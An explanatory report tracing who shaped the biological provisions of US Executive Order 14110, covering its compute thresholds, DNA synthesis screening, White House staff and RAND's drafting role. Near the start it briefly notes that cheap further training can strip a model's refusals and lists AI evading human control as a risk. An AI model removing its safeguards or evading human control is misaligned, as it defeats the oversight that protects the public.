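# Who shaped the biological provisions of US Executive Order 14110

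## What did the order say about biology, and what counts as evidence of influence?

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a directive to US federal agencies that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it dealt with immigration, workers, civil rights, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. But it required companies to report on certain large AI models, with a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. It also made federal research money conditional on buying any synthetic DNA from suppliers that check their orders, and it commissioned studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the federal National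 Institute of Standards and Technology.

How the biological rules got into the order is only partly known. White House staff, the think tank RAND, AI companies, scientists who design proteins, biosecurity policy groups and the national laboratories all had some interest in the subject, and there is some evidence that each influenced the rules. Weighing that evidence requires reading the order, knowing roughly how executive orders get written, and deciding which kinds of evidence to trust most.

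### The biological provisions

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is an AI model trained on a large and varied body of data so that people can use it for many purposes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is a typical example. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications.

Section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set five conditions for a model. It had to be trained on broad data. It generally had to learn by self-supervision, predicting held-back pieces of its training data without human labels. It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. It had to work across a wide range of contexts. And it had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy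 or public health. The first of three examples of such tasks was making it much easier for "non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons, an abbreviation that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The other two were powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove its refusals.

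The definition suits chatbots much better than biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genes or other biological molecules. In a guide to the order, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as their example of such a tool. They wrote that a malicious user might ask a chatbot for information and help with a plan, while a design tool could help its user design a new pathogen or toxin, or alter a dangerous genetic sequence just enough that a supplier's check no longer recognizes it.

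The order never uses the phrase "biological design tool". Its closest wording is in section 4.4(a), which refers to "generative AI models trained on biological data", and section 4.2, which refers to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Sequence data are records of the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. The drafters therefore covered the category without using policy analysts' name for it, which makes it harder to trace the text to an outside paper.

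**Evaluation (section 4.1).** NIST had 270 days to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities that could cause harm, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find flaws or harmful capabilities in an AI system. Over the same period, the Department of Energy had to plan and, as far as money and law allowed, build testbeds and tools for judging whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The tools had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so the department had to look beyond models already on the market.

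**Company reporting (section 4.2).** This is the part of the order with legal force over private firms. It rests on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the parameters of the finished model), how they protected both from theft, and the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST finished its guidelines, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. This interim requirement did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, which section 3(k) lists alongside biological ones. Scharre pointed out that the order did not require companies to seek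 approval before releasing a model, and left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

The drafters based the reporting requirement on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unless the Secretary of Commerce later set other technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Where the lower threshold came from is one of the harder questions about the order, and a later section discusses it.

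Section 4.2 also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, starting at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, estimated that this would take about 50,000 of the best AI chips of the day, and assumed that a training run would use 30 percent of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, 3 × 10^19 operations per second, a cluster would take about 39 days to reach the 10^26 threshold and about 56 minutes to reach the 10^23 threshold.

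Scharre reported that, according to administration officials, the higher threshold was meant to cover future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. In Fist's own reading, the lower threshold was aimed at application-specific biological models that the general definition would miss. He thought this made sense because he saw such models as a fairly clear route to serious harm in the near term.

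Fist's reading is plausible, but it exposes an inconsistency in the text. The reporting duty in 4.2(a) falls on developers of dual-use foundation models, which by definition have broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. The interim rule in 4.2(b) applies the duty to "any model" above the thresholds, including one trained almost entirely on protein sequences, which may be far smaller. Read strictly, many biological design tools would cross the threshold but not meet the definition. A late insertion could explain the inconsistency, but so could a single drafter in a hurry, and the text gives no way to choose between them. The lower figure also appears only once. A neighboring provision, on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, uses 10^26 alone, though its stated concern is cyberattacks and the drafters may have seen no reason to mention biology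 there.

Section 4.4(a) commissioned two risk assessments, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". For one of them, the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI could help counter them. The department was to consult the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside model evaluators. Its report to the president had to identify which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication or use.

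The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, to study AI and biosecurity. This more technical study was to cover how AI could raise or reduce biological risk, and the security implications of training generative models on data that the government owns, hosts or funds, "especially those associated with pathogens and omics studies". The order defines omics as covering the nucleic acids, proteins and other molecules that make up a cell. Whoever wrote the passage on training data knew that biological models depend heavily on public databases, many of them federally funded.

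**Synthesis screening (section 4.4(b)).** Biologists routinely order custom DNA by mail from commercial suppliers. Most orders are harmless, but some sequences encode toxins or make a pathogen more dangerous, and a skilled person can rebuild certain viruses entirely from synthetic pieces. Screening means comparing the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the buyer is. Suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily for years, and federal guidance dated from 2010.

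The mechanism in the order has several stages:

1. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a screening framework, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking both orders and customers.
2. NIST was to start work with industry over the same period on technical specifications and on the secure handling of databases of dangerous sequences.
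3. Within 180 days of the framework, every agency that funds life-sciences research was to make it a condition of funding that grantees buy only from suppliers that follow it.
4. The Department of Homeland Security was to develop stress tests of the screening systems and report on the results each year.

The requirement therefore falls on the buyer. Suppliers did not have to screen, but those that declined would lose customers with federal grants. CSET expected this to cover most biological research but noted that it would miss a lone actor who needs no grant. The subsection's only stated link to AI is a clause about AI's potential to substantially increase the risk of misuse of synthetic nucleic acids. Nothing else in the subsection depends on AI, which is one reason to suspect that the idea is older than the order.

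**Federal data (section 4.7).** The Chief Data Officer Council, a body of agency data officials, had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews of government data. Agencies then had 180 days to review the data in their inventories and deal with the most serious risks, including the risk that someone might use a dataset to train an AI system that helps with CBRN weapons. The drafters also considered data that are dangerous only in combination.

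Biology also appeared in two minor places. Section 2(a) put biotechnology first in a list of AI's most pressing security risks, and section 8(b) required the health department to consider the section 4 findings when planning how to regulate AI in drug development.

### How an executive order gets written

President Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (National Archives, 1962) sets out the formal route for issuing an executive order. The originating agency sends a draft to what is now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. If OMB's director approves it, the Attorney General reviews its form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register then checks it for clerical errors before it goes to the president.

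In practice, more people handle the text than this suggests. Bale's *A Norm Restored?* describes the process, drawing on his time as an OMB official. The person who has the idea for an order, often a senior White House aide or agency official, usually writes the first draft and, in OMB's jargon, "has the pen". OMB circulates the draft, and agencies send back comments on policy and law, complain about money, defend their jurisdiction and sometimes argue heatedly over one word. Many orders go through three or more drafts. OMB's lawyers arbitrate these disputes but defer considerably to the person with the pen. The president seldom gets involved before the end.

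Presidents follow this route by custom and face no penalty for departing from it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, notes that presidents have issued important orders without following it, and cites a suggestion that they may be more inclined to do so when they fear leaks. Bale reported that the Biden White House had restored OMB's review after the first Trump administration largely abandoned it. Order 14110 therefore probably went through something like the normal process, and the departments with duties under section 4.4 probably had a chance to edit those duties. This is an inference from general practice, not from any record of this order.

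The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied more than 500 executive orders and, according to a review in the Yale Journal on Regulation, found that agencies outside the president's own office wrote some 44 to 49 percent of them almost entirely. We therefore can't assume that White House staff write most orders. Half of the orders in his sample took 33 days or less to produce, though the mean was 76 days and the slowest took 1,646.

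Rudalevige could do this because he worked in archives. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* describes how Rudalevige searched OMB's old files and found over 200 drafts that no president ever issued. Nobody can yet do the same for Order 14110. The law requires publication of a signed order, with some exceptions, but not of its drafts, and the White House's papers are closed. According to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public cannot file requests for Biden's presidential records until 20 January 2030, although the library may open some earlier. Even then, archivists will review the records first. A National Archives (2026) notice on Biden's vice-presidential emails shows that confidential advice is one of the restricted categories, and an outsider's memo to a White House aide could well fall into it. The records law is also in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *White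 House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reported that a federal judge upheld the duty to preserve White House records in May 2026, and the case was before an appeals court in October, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

Leaks are the exception. Three days before the signing, Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) described a 111-page draft dated 23 October. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) also quoted from a draft. Apart from an ellipsis, the sentence Axios quoted, about building on earlier steps to make AI comply with federal law, matches section 2(d) of the signed order word for word, which suggests the leaked text was close to final. A draft from the last week can reveal late changes, but not who proposed a provision in August.

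### Ranking the evidence

People can influence an order's biological provisions in several ways. Someone may have persuaded officials to include biology in an AI order without ever seeing a draft. Someone else may have supplied one number and had no say in the rest. An agency may have rewritten a passage whose purpose it did not choose. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and much of the confusion over who "wrote" the provisions comes from failing to distinguish between these kinds of influence.

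Dated drafts and internal records are the best evidence of influence. An email proposing language, followed by a draft that adopts it, would settle most questions about who shaped a provision. Almost no such records are public for this order.

First-hand testimony, in which a named person describes what they did or saw, comes next. Its value depends on how close that person was to the drafting and on what they stood to gain. People overstate their part in a success and understate it once the success becomes controversial, so an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a boast. Even an honest participant may have seen only a small part of a process that involved a dozen agencies.

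Reporting from unnamed sources ranks below that, because readers cannot judge the source's position or motives. It is much stronger evidence when the reporter has seen documents or when outlets with different sources agree. Two articles that rely on the same anonymous official count as one piece of evidence.

Matching wording does not by itself show that an outside paper influenced the order. Section 3(b) defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can predict, recommend or decide things in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". If a think tank had published exactly this definition a month earlier, the match would not show that the drafters copied it, because the definition comes from a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which both could have used. The order cites that statute. Where the order cites no source, a match could mean that officials copied the paper, that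 the paper's writers had heard what officials were planning, or that both drew on a third document. Taylor (2023), in *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*, wrote that the order "echoes" priorities from a report by the Department of Energy's laboratories. That may be right, but one would expect the same similarity if the department had told the White House and its own laboratories the same thing.

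If the order and an outside document share a common phrase, such as "lowering the barrier", that is very weak evidence of influence. A shared odd number, unusual pairing of conditions or mistake is much stronger evidence, particularly if the outside document is clearly earlier and its author is known to have been in touch with the drafters. The lack of a match is only weak evidence against influence, since several rounds of agency edits can remove an adviser's wording but keep the idea.

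Timing is the weakest of the five. Bill Drexel of CNAS discussed section 4.4 alongside a warning about AI and bioweapons that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a Senate committee in July 2023. The warning came early enough that it could have influenced the order, but many people were giving similar warnings that summer, and officials may have made up their minds before any of them spoke. Timing is more useful for ruling claims out. A 111-page draft already existed on 23 October, so a proposal that first appeared after that date is unlikely to be the source of anything in the draft.

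## Who wrote the order inside the White House?

There is good evidence that Bruce Reed, one of President Biden's three deputy chiefs of staff, led the work on the order. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile from the week of the signing, says he led its creation, and its reporter interviewed him twice. But the order is long, and Reed may not have written every part of it. There is much less evidence about who wrote the biological provisions.

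### From spring to October 2023

AI was a fairly minor concern in the Biden White House at first. Tim Wu, who worked there on competition policy, recalled that in early 2021 Reed gave him a handwritten list of technology problems with AI at the bottom. In October 2022 OSTP, the White House science office, released its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 73-page set of principles on issues such as algorithmic discrimination and privacy. Alondra Nelson worked on it under Reed's guidance while she was head of OSTP.

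ChatGPT changed White House priorities, and apparently Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February 2023, did too. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond's CNN report from June 2023, describes an Oval Office meeting in early April at which an aide had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Zients, Reed and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser and Nelson's successor at OSTP, attended. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden told his aides that AI should be a top priority.

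From that spring, the chief of staff's office led meetings of senior officials on AI two or three times a week. By October, Reed was chairing them three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. Regular attendees included Prabhakar, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, and Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council. The Politico profile lists no biodefense specialists among the attendees, although the biodefense staff of the National Security Council (NSC) worked under Sullivan.

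Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had worked on cybersecurity and AI, joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI in June 2023. He told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the order built on the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made in July 2023. In the same interview, he called Elizabeth Kelly, who later ran the government's new AI Safety Institute, "a key partner in the executive order", but he didn't say which parts she worked on.

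It isn't clear when drafting began. In June, officials told Diamond that they were preparing several executive orders for that summer. In August, an Associated Press interviewer asked Prabhakar about a planned order, and she would say only that further measures would come "fast" (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*). Early in October, Biden told his cabinet that AI would affect the work of every department. The leaked draft dates from later that month.

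Officials may have merged several smaller orders into one, or a single order may have run late. If the writing began in June, it took more than four months, well above the average in Rudalevige's sample of executive orders. "Preparing" an order can also mean collecting ideas for it, so officials may have started writing the text much later. Either way, outsiders had several months to make suggestions.

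### How much did the people in charge care about biology?

Before the signing, the order's leaders talked mostly about subjects other than biology. Diamond listed misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity as the subjects of the White House meetings. CSET's *Summer of AI Action*, a dated list of White House announcements from May to August 2023, has no entry devoted to biology. This omission is weak evidence that biology got little attention, because the entries are short and one covers the company commitments, which included testing for security threats.

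Reed himself worried most about deception. In the spring he hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Reed had helped set up. They warned him that AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed told Politico that the meeting hardened his view of the technology, and that voice cloning was among the things that kept him up at night.

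At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried out ChatGPT, and one participant asked whether it could make a bioweapon. It couldn't. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, also briefed White House officials on the danger, bringing a box of test tubes. The cabinet anecdote is good evidence that the idea had reached the top of the government by the summer. It is little evidence of how the order was drafted, since Politico didn't identify the questioner or report that anyone acted on the answer.

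Reed's best-known remark on the subject is that the White House worried about do-it-yourself bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". He gave the two dangers equal weight, and he had a political reason to sound balanced. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, said that she and her allies spent the late summer trying to keep the White House focused on existing harms such as algorithmic bias. Reed said that both sides of that debate were right and that his job was "to lose sleep over both".

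The remark does make it unlikely that Reed pushed for the biological provisions in any detail. He was a careful editor. A California legislator recalled finding him at three or four in the morning, reworking the state's 2018 privacy bill. But he also told Politico that people who make technology policy don't have to understand how the technology works, and can take a common-sense view of its benefits and harms. A separate computing threshold for biological models doesn't sound like the idea of someone who thinks that way. More likely, a specialist proposed it and Reed let it through.

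Prabhakar came closer to the subject when the Associated Press asked her in August which uses of AI concerned her. Her first example was that people could coax a chatbot into explaining "how to build a weapon", but she didn't say what kind of weapon before moving on to facial recognition and privacy. Nothing she said in the interview shows that she made a technical argument about biological models, though she could certainly have followed one, as an applied physicist who had run the Defense Department's advanced research agency.

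Buchanan, one of the few people who had worked closely on the order, emphasized biology most in his public comments. When the podcast's host asked him for a preview of the AI Safety Institute's first guidance, his first example was tests to make sure a model doesn't increase the risk of biological weapons. He said this in June 2024, almost eight months after the signing, and by then he was describing how the government was carrying out the order.

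Vice President Kamala Harris also gave the danger more prominence than Reed did. Two days after Biden signed the order, she warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions of lives, as Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. Her staff presumably prepared the speech while the order was being finalized, so the warning probably reflects a view already common in the White House by late October.

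These statements suggest that the order's leaders accepted biological risk as one serious danger among several. But none of them spoke publicly about biological design tools, omics data or suppliers of synthetic DNA, all of which the order covers in some detail. That is a reason to look for the people who wrote these provisions among lower-ranking staff or outside the White House.

### The officials who handled biology

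The White House had people who knew about biological weapons. The NSC had a directorate for global health security and biodefense, and *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing* announced that the incoming administration had asked Beth Cameron to rebuild it. Cameron came from Moniz and Rohlfing's organization, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Raj Panjabi, a primary care doctor, succeeded her.

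Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, was the directorate's senior director in 2023. In July of that year the White House announced a new Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Friedrichs also led, according to HSToday. Shankar Sundaram was also the NSC's senior director for biodefense under Biden and then returned to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to *Shivshankar Sundaram*, published by the laboratory. By late November 2023, Sundaram was at the NSC and Friedrichs was attending meetings for the pandemic office. The top biodefense job may therefore have changed hands during or just after the drafting, which makes it harder to credit either man with the provisions.

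Below them, David Stiefel was at various times the NSC's director for biodefense, the directorate's deputy head and its acting head. He oversaw policy on biosecurity and on "mitigation of biotechnology risk", according to *David Stiefel*, a biography from NTI, which he later joined. If the NSC's biodefense staff drafted any part of section 4.4, Stiefel is an obvious candidate. But the biography lists presidential documents he worked on, including the 2022 biodefense strategy and a plan for protecting food and agriculture, and the AI order is not among them. People usually include their successes in a biography, so the omission is slight evidence against a large role.

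Daniel Gastfriend, the NSC's director for biodefense and pandemic preparedness, spoke at a briefing for congressional staff, co-hosted by NTI, that included a panel on AI and biotechnology. So AI became part of the biodefense staff's work, but the event doesn't show that Gastfriend was working on it in 2023.

The best list of White House officials who followed the subject comes from a meeting held after the signing. On 29 November 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought 51 people to a Washington hotel to discuss what rules the government should add to those in the order. The attendee list in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) includes ten people from the White House:

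| Office | Attendees |
|---|---|
| National Security Council | Ben Buchanan, Teddy Collins, Natalie de Graaf, Robert Fisher, Daniel Singer, Shankar Sundaram |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Paul Friedrichs, Chandresh Harjivan |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Lala Qadir, Gopal Sarma |

Ten people is a large turnout for a meeting on one part of a very broad order, and Buchanan's attendance in person is significant. The list shows that the AI staff and the biodefense staff were discussing biological risk together within a month of the signing, though they may have started only because the order gave them work to do. The discussion was also mainly about chatbots and other general models, and only briefly covered biological design tools.

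Collins appears to be the Tantum Collins who, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind before he handled AI and national security at OSTP. GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, listed him as a former official who would spend the 2023–24 academic year at Harvard, but by the end of November 2023 he was at the NSC. So it is uncertain whether he was in government while his colleagues were writing the order.

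The new pandemic office probably had little to do with the text, since it was only a few months old when Biden signed the order. Friedrichs invited David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine, to join the office, and Relman's responsibilities included the security of "genomics and other 'omics data" and the overlap between biology and AI, according to CISAC's *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*. There is no evidence that he worked at the White House in 2023. The order also uses the word "omics", but biologists use it constantly, so it is weak evidence that he contributed.

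No White House official appears to have said publicly that they drafted or negotiated the biological provisions. Buchanan's remark about Kelly is the closest thing to first-hand testimony about who worked on the order, but it concerns the order as a whole. Part of the reason may be that biosecurity work was spread across many people and agencies. Three former officials told the Washington Post that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The same story notes that no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. In November 2023, a policy brief on the website of The Republic of Agora (2023) was still urging the national security adviser to designate a lead on biosafety. Several people could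 therefore each have written a few sentences without regarding themselves as an author of the order.

### What the administration had already decided

Even without a named author, we can test whether officials needed outsiders to give them these ideas by checking which ones the administration had adopted before AI became urgent. Nobody had to bring those ideas to officials in the summer of 2023.

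Concern about biological data passes this test. On 12 September 2022 Biden signed an executive order to build up American biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and one of its aims was to use biological data better and secure them, as BioWorld reported. The AI order's passages on pathogen data and on security reviews of federal datasets address the same concern and a new one, that someone could use the data to train a harmful model.

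The government also had a network of officials already working on biological threats. Stiefel led the review that produced the National Biodefense Strategy and its implementation plan, which Biden signed in 2022. In Devex's *The vision is to transform global health security*, Panjabi said that about 16 departments and agencies were working on the update, and described the strategy as essentially the country's pandemic preparedness plan. When Reed's team turned to AI the next year, it could consult people across the government who had recently spent months agreeing on biodefense policy. The studies and risk assessments in section 4.4 could therefore quite plausibly have come from inside the government. Officials also routinely ask a department for a report or the National Academies for a study.

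Screening of DNA orders is the clearest example of an older idea. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, the health department updated its voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2023, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity had been recommending mandatory screening for decades. OSTP's later framework built on the 2023 guidance, according to *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Outsiders had helped to develop the idea, and speakers on a CSET panel credited years of work by researchers, biosecurity experts and DNA suppliers. But by 2023 officials already knew the proposal well. They still needed a reason to make it binding and a document to put it in.

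In October 2023, the month the president signed the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was also working on a related problem. Under a deadline from Congress, it asked the public for comments on the oversight of risky pathogen research. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released the following April, presents the screening work as something the president directed in the AI order and as a way to manage the risks of AI. An agency would describe the work this way whether it had been assigned the task or had proposed the idea itself, so the description doesn't show where the idea came from.

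The test is limited because insiders and outsiders were hard to separate. Cameron brought NTI's expertise into the NSC in 2021, Sundaram came from a national laboratory, and Buchanan came from a university. An official who held an idea in 2022 could have brought it from an outside group a few years earlier. So even if the test shows that nobody needed to lobby the White House for DNA screening in 2023, the idea may still have come from outside the government.

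The test gives a different result for the rules on AI models. The biodefense strategy and the biotechnology order came before ChatGPT's popularity made AI a White House priority, and there is no sign that either set reporting rules for models or a threshold for training compute. By the summer of 2023, outsiders were sending in material on AI and biology. On 8 July, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to OSTP's open request for views on a national AI strategy with a comment it published as *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023). Officials had nearly four months to use the comment before the signing, but it was one of the responses to an open request, and nothing shows that the drafters read it.

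Whoever set the lower threshold for biological models had to know roughly how much computing power such models used. The senior biodefense officials mostly had backgrounds in medicine, public health and security policy. Buchanan and some of OSTP's staff knew AI well, so the White House could have worked out the figure itself. But it had less earlier policy to build on for this provision than for any other, and outside technical help, including the help RAND reportedly gave with the drafting, would have made the most difference here.

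## How much did RAND contribute?

RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, probably drafted some text for the order. Its spokespeople have confirmed that RAND researchers advised the White House, and Politico reported that the researchers supplied written drafts. No public evidence shows which passages they drafted, or whether any dealt with biology.

RAND was well placed to help. It runs four research centers for the government on national and homeland security, so it routinely answers officials' questions. Its president, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSC and OSTP, the two White House offices that handled AI and biological risk. He led policy on technology and national security there before joining RAND in July 2022, according to his official biography for a House hearing, *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Earlier, he was the founding director of CSET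 and ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence agencies.

Matheny also knew Ben Buchanan, one of the few people who had worked closely on the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to report that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET while Matheny was at the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. Buchanan stayed on after Matheny left, and told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

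Jeff Alstott is the most important RAND researcher here. He had also held posts at OSTP and the NSC, and before that he managed research programs at IARPA on subjects that included AI and biosecurity. Few people in Washington had worked on both. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said that he and Alstott had recently left government, which was badly short of AI experts and also lacked biosecurity experts. Alstott advised any agency with this problem to solve it by "making friends", according to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023).

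A shared employer is not evidence that RAND helped draft the order, though it could explain why officials might have called a former colleague at RAND.

### Recommendations, drafts and authorship

The claim that RAND helped draft the order comes mainly from a Politico story by Brendan Bordelon, published in mid-December 2023, about six weeks after the signing. Several later accounts repeat parts of the story, but they all rely on the same reporting and so add no independent evidence.

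The fullest of these accounts is a letter to Matheny, dated 13 September 2024, from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted, days before the signing, that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Cruz didn't quote Matheny or identify his audience. He also wrote that, according to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. The description fits Alstott, who gave that as his job title to the Senate.

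RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimize RAND's role. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND was an "influence operation" because it was "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. The opinion site Liberty Nation repeated these remarks.

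The researcher has a point about how much RAND concedes by using the word "recommendations". Someone who drafts a passage at an official's request may only be putting the official's decision into legal language, while someone who makes the initial recommendation may have supplied the decision itself. RAND's modest-sounding account could therefore describe more influence over policy than Cruz's account of written drafts does. But the researcher's judgment is not independent evidence of what happened, because nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that the researcher saw the drafting.

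Authorship is a stronger claim than either, and the evidence for it is poor. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a news site's summary of the Politico story, said that RAND's consulting included "drafting the final documents". This goes further than Cruz did, although he had every reason to play up RAND's role. The site offered no quotation or document in support, and it quoted a RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, only on RAND's general practice of sharing its research with policymakers. If the order went through something like the usual review, agencies and White House lawyers could have rewritten whatever RAND sent. Nobody has suggested that RAND had a say in which of their changes to accept.

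The reference to section 4 is also imprecise. That section contains almost all of the biological provisions, but it also covers critical infrastructure, computer-generated images and video, and a future national security memorandum. Someone could have drafted several pages of it without working on biology. Alstott's background makes that unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether he worked on the computing thresholds, DNA screening, the studies of biological risk or some combination of these.

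RAND gave a fuller account in 2025, after President Trump revoked the order. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" when policymakers asked. This is consistent with the remark Cruz attributed to Matheny, who could have been describing work his staff did without him.

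By then RAND had good reason to play down its part, because it was working for an administration that disliked the order and Fox was running a hostile article about RAND's president. It still acknowledged helping, so the acknowledgment is fairly reliable. Its claim that officials had asked for the help deserves a little more caution, because it makes RAND look responsive rather than pushy. RAND didn't name the officials or say what it sent them.

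Cruz asked for roughly that information. In his letter, he gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and identify everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication. A complete answer that included the drafts would be better evidence than anything now public.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's second argument, which anyone can check, was that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Senate testimony by a senior RAND official. The official was Alstott, who presented *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) to a subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The table lists his recommendations beside the closest provisions in the Federal Register text.

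| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in the order | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Require reporting of large computing clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced AI chips. Require adequate cybersecurity, and identity checks on anyone running a very large computation. | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. | The reporting idea matches, at a higher threshold. The customer rules cover only foreigners, and clusters have no general security standard to meet. |
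| Require developers to protect powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations. | Developers above 10^26 operations report how they protect their models. | The number matches. Developers must describe their security but need not improve it. |
| Require independent assessment before, during and after training, with the option of holding back an unsafe model. | Developers report the results of their red-teaming. | The order requires no independent assessor and gives nobody the power to stop a release. |
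| Create a safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety and security problems. | None in section 4. | No match. |
| Require identity checks on customers of gene synthesis services, including cloud laboratories, and of gene synthesis machines. | OSTP's framework covers customer screening, and federal grantees buy only from firms that follow it. | The subject matches, but firms may decline. The order doesn't name cloud laboratories or benchtop machines. |
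| Require screening of synthesized genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, using a universal and continuously updated system. | OSTP's framework covers sequence screening, with the same funding condition. | The subject matches, but the order sets no length and firms may decline. |

The order therefore deals with the subjects of five recommendations but adopts none of them in full. Cruz's word "captures" is too strong, and it is wrong for the safe harbor, which section 4 does not include. The closest provision in that section is for a new advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which was to advise the Department of Homeland Security on matters including incident response. The order gave companies no legal protection for anything they told the board.

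The order fell furthest short of the third recommendation, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He told the senators that government should be able to give a model "a green light or a red light". The order gave nobody that power and only directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating risky models.

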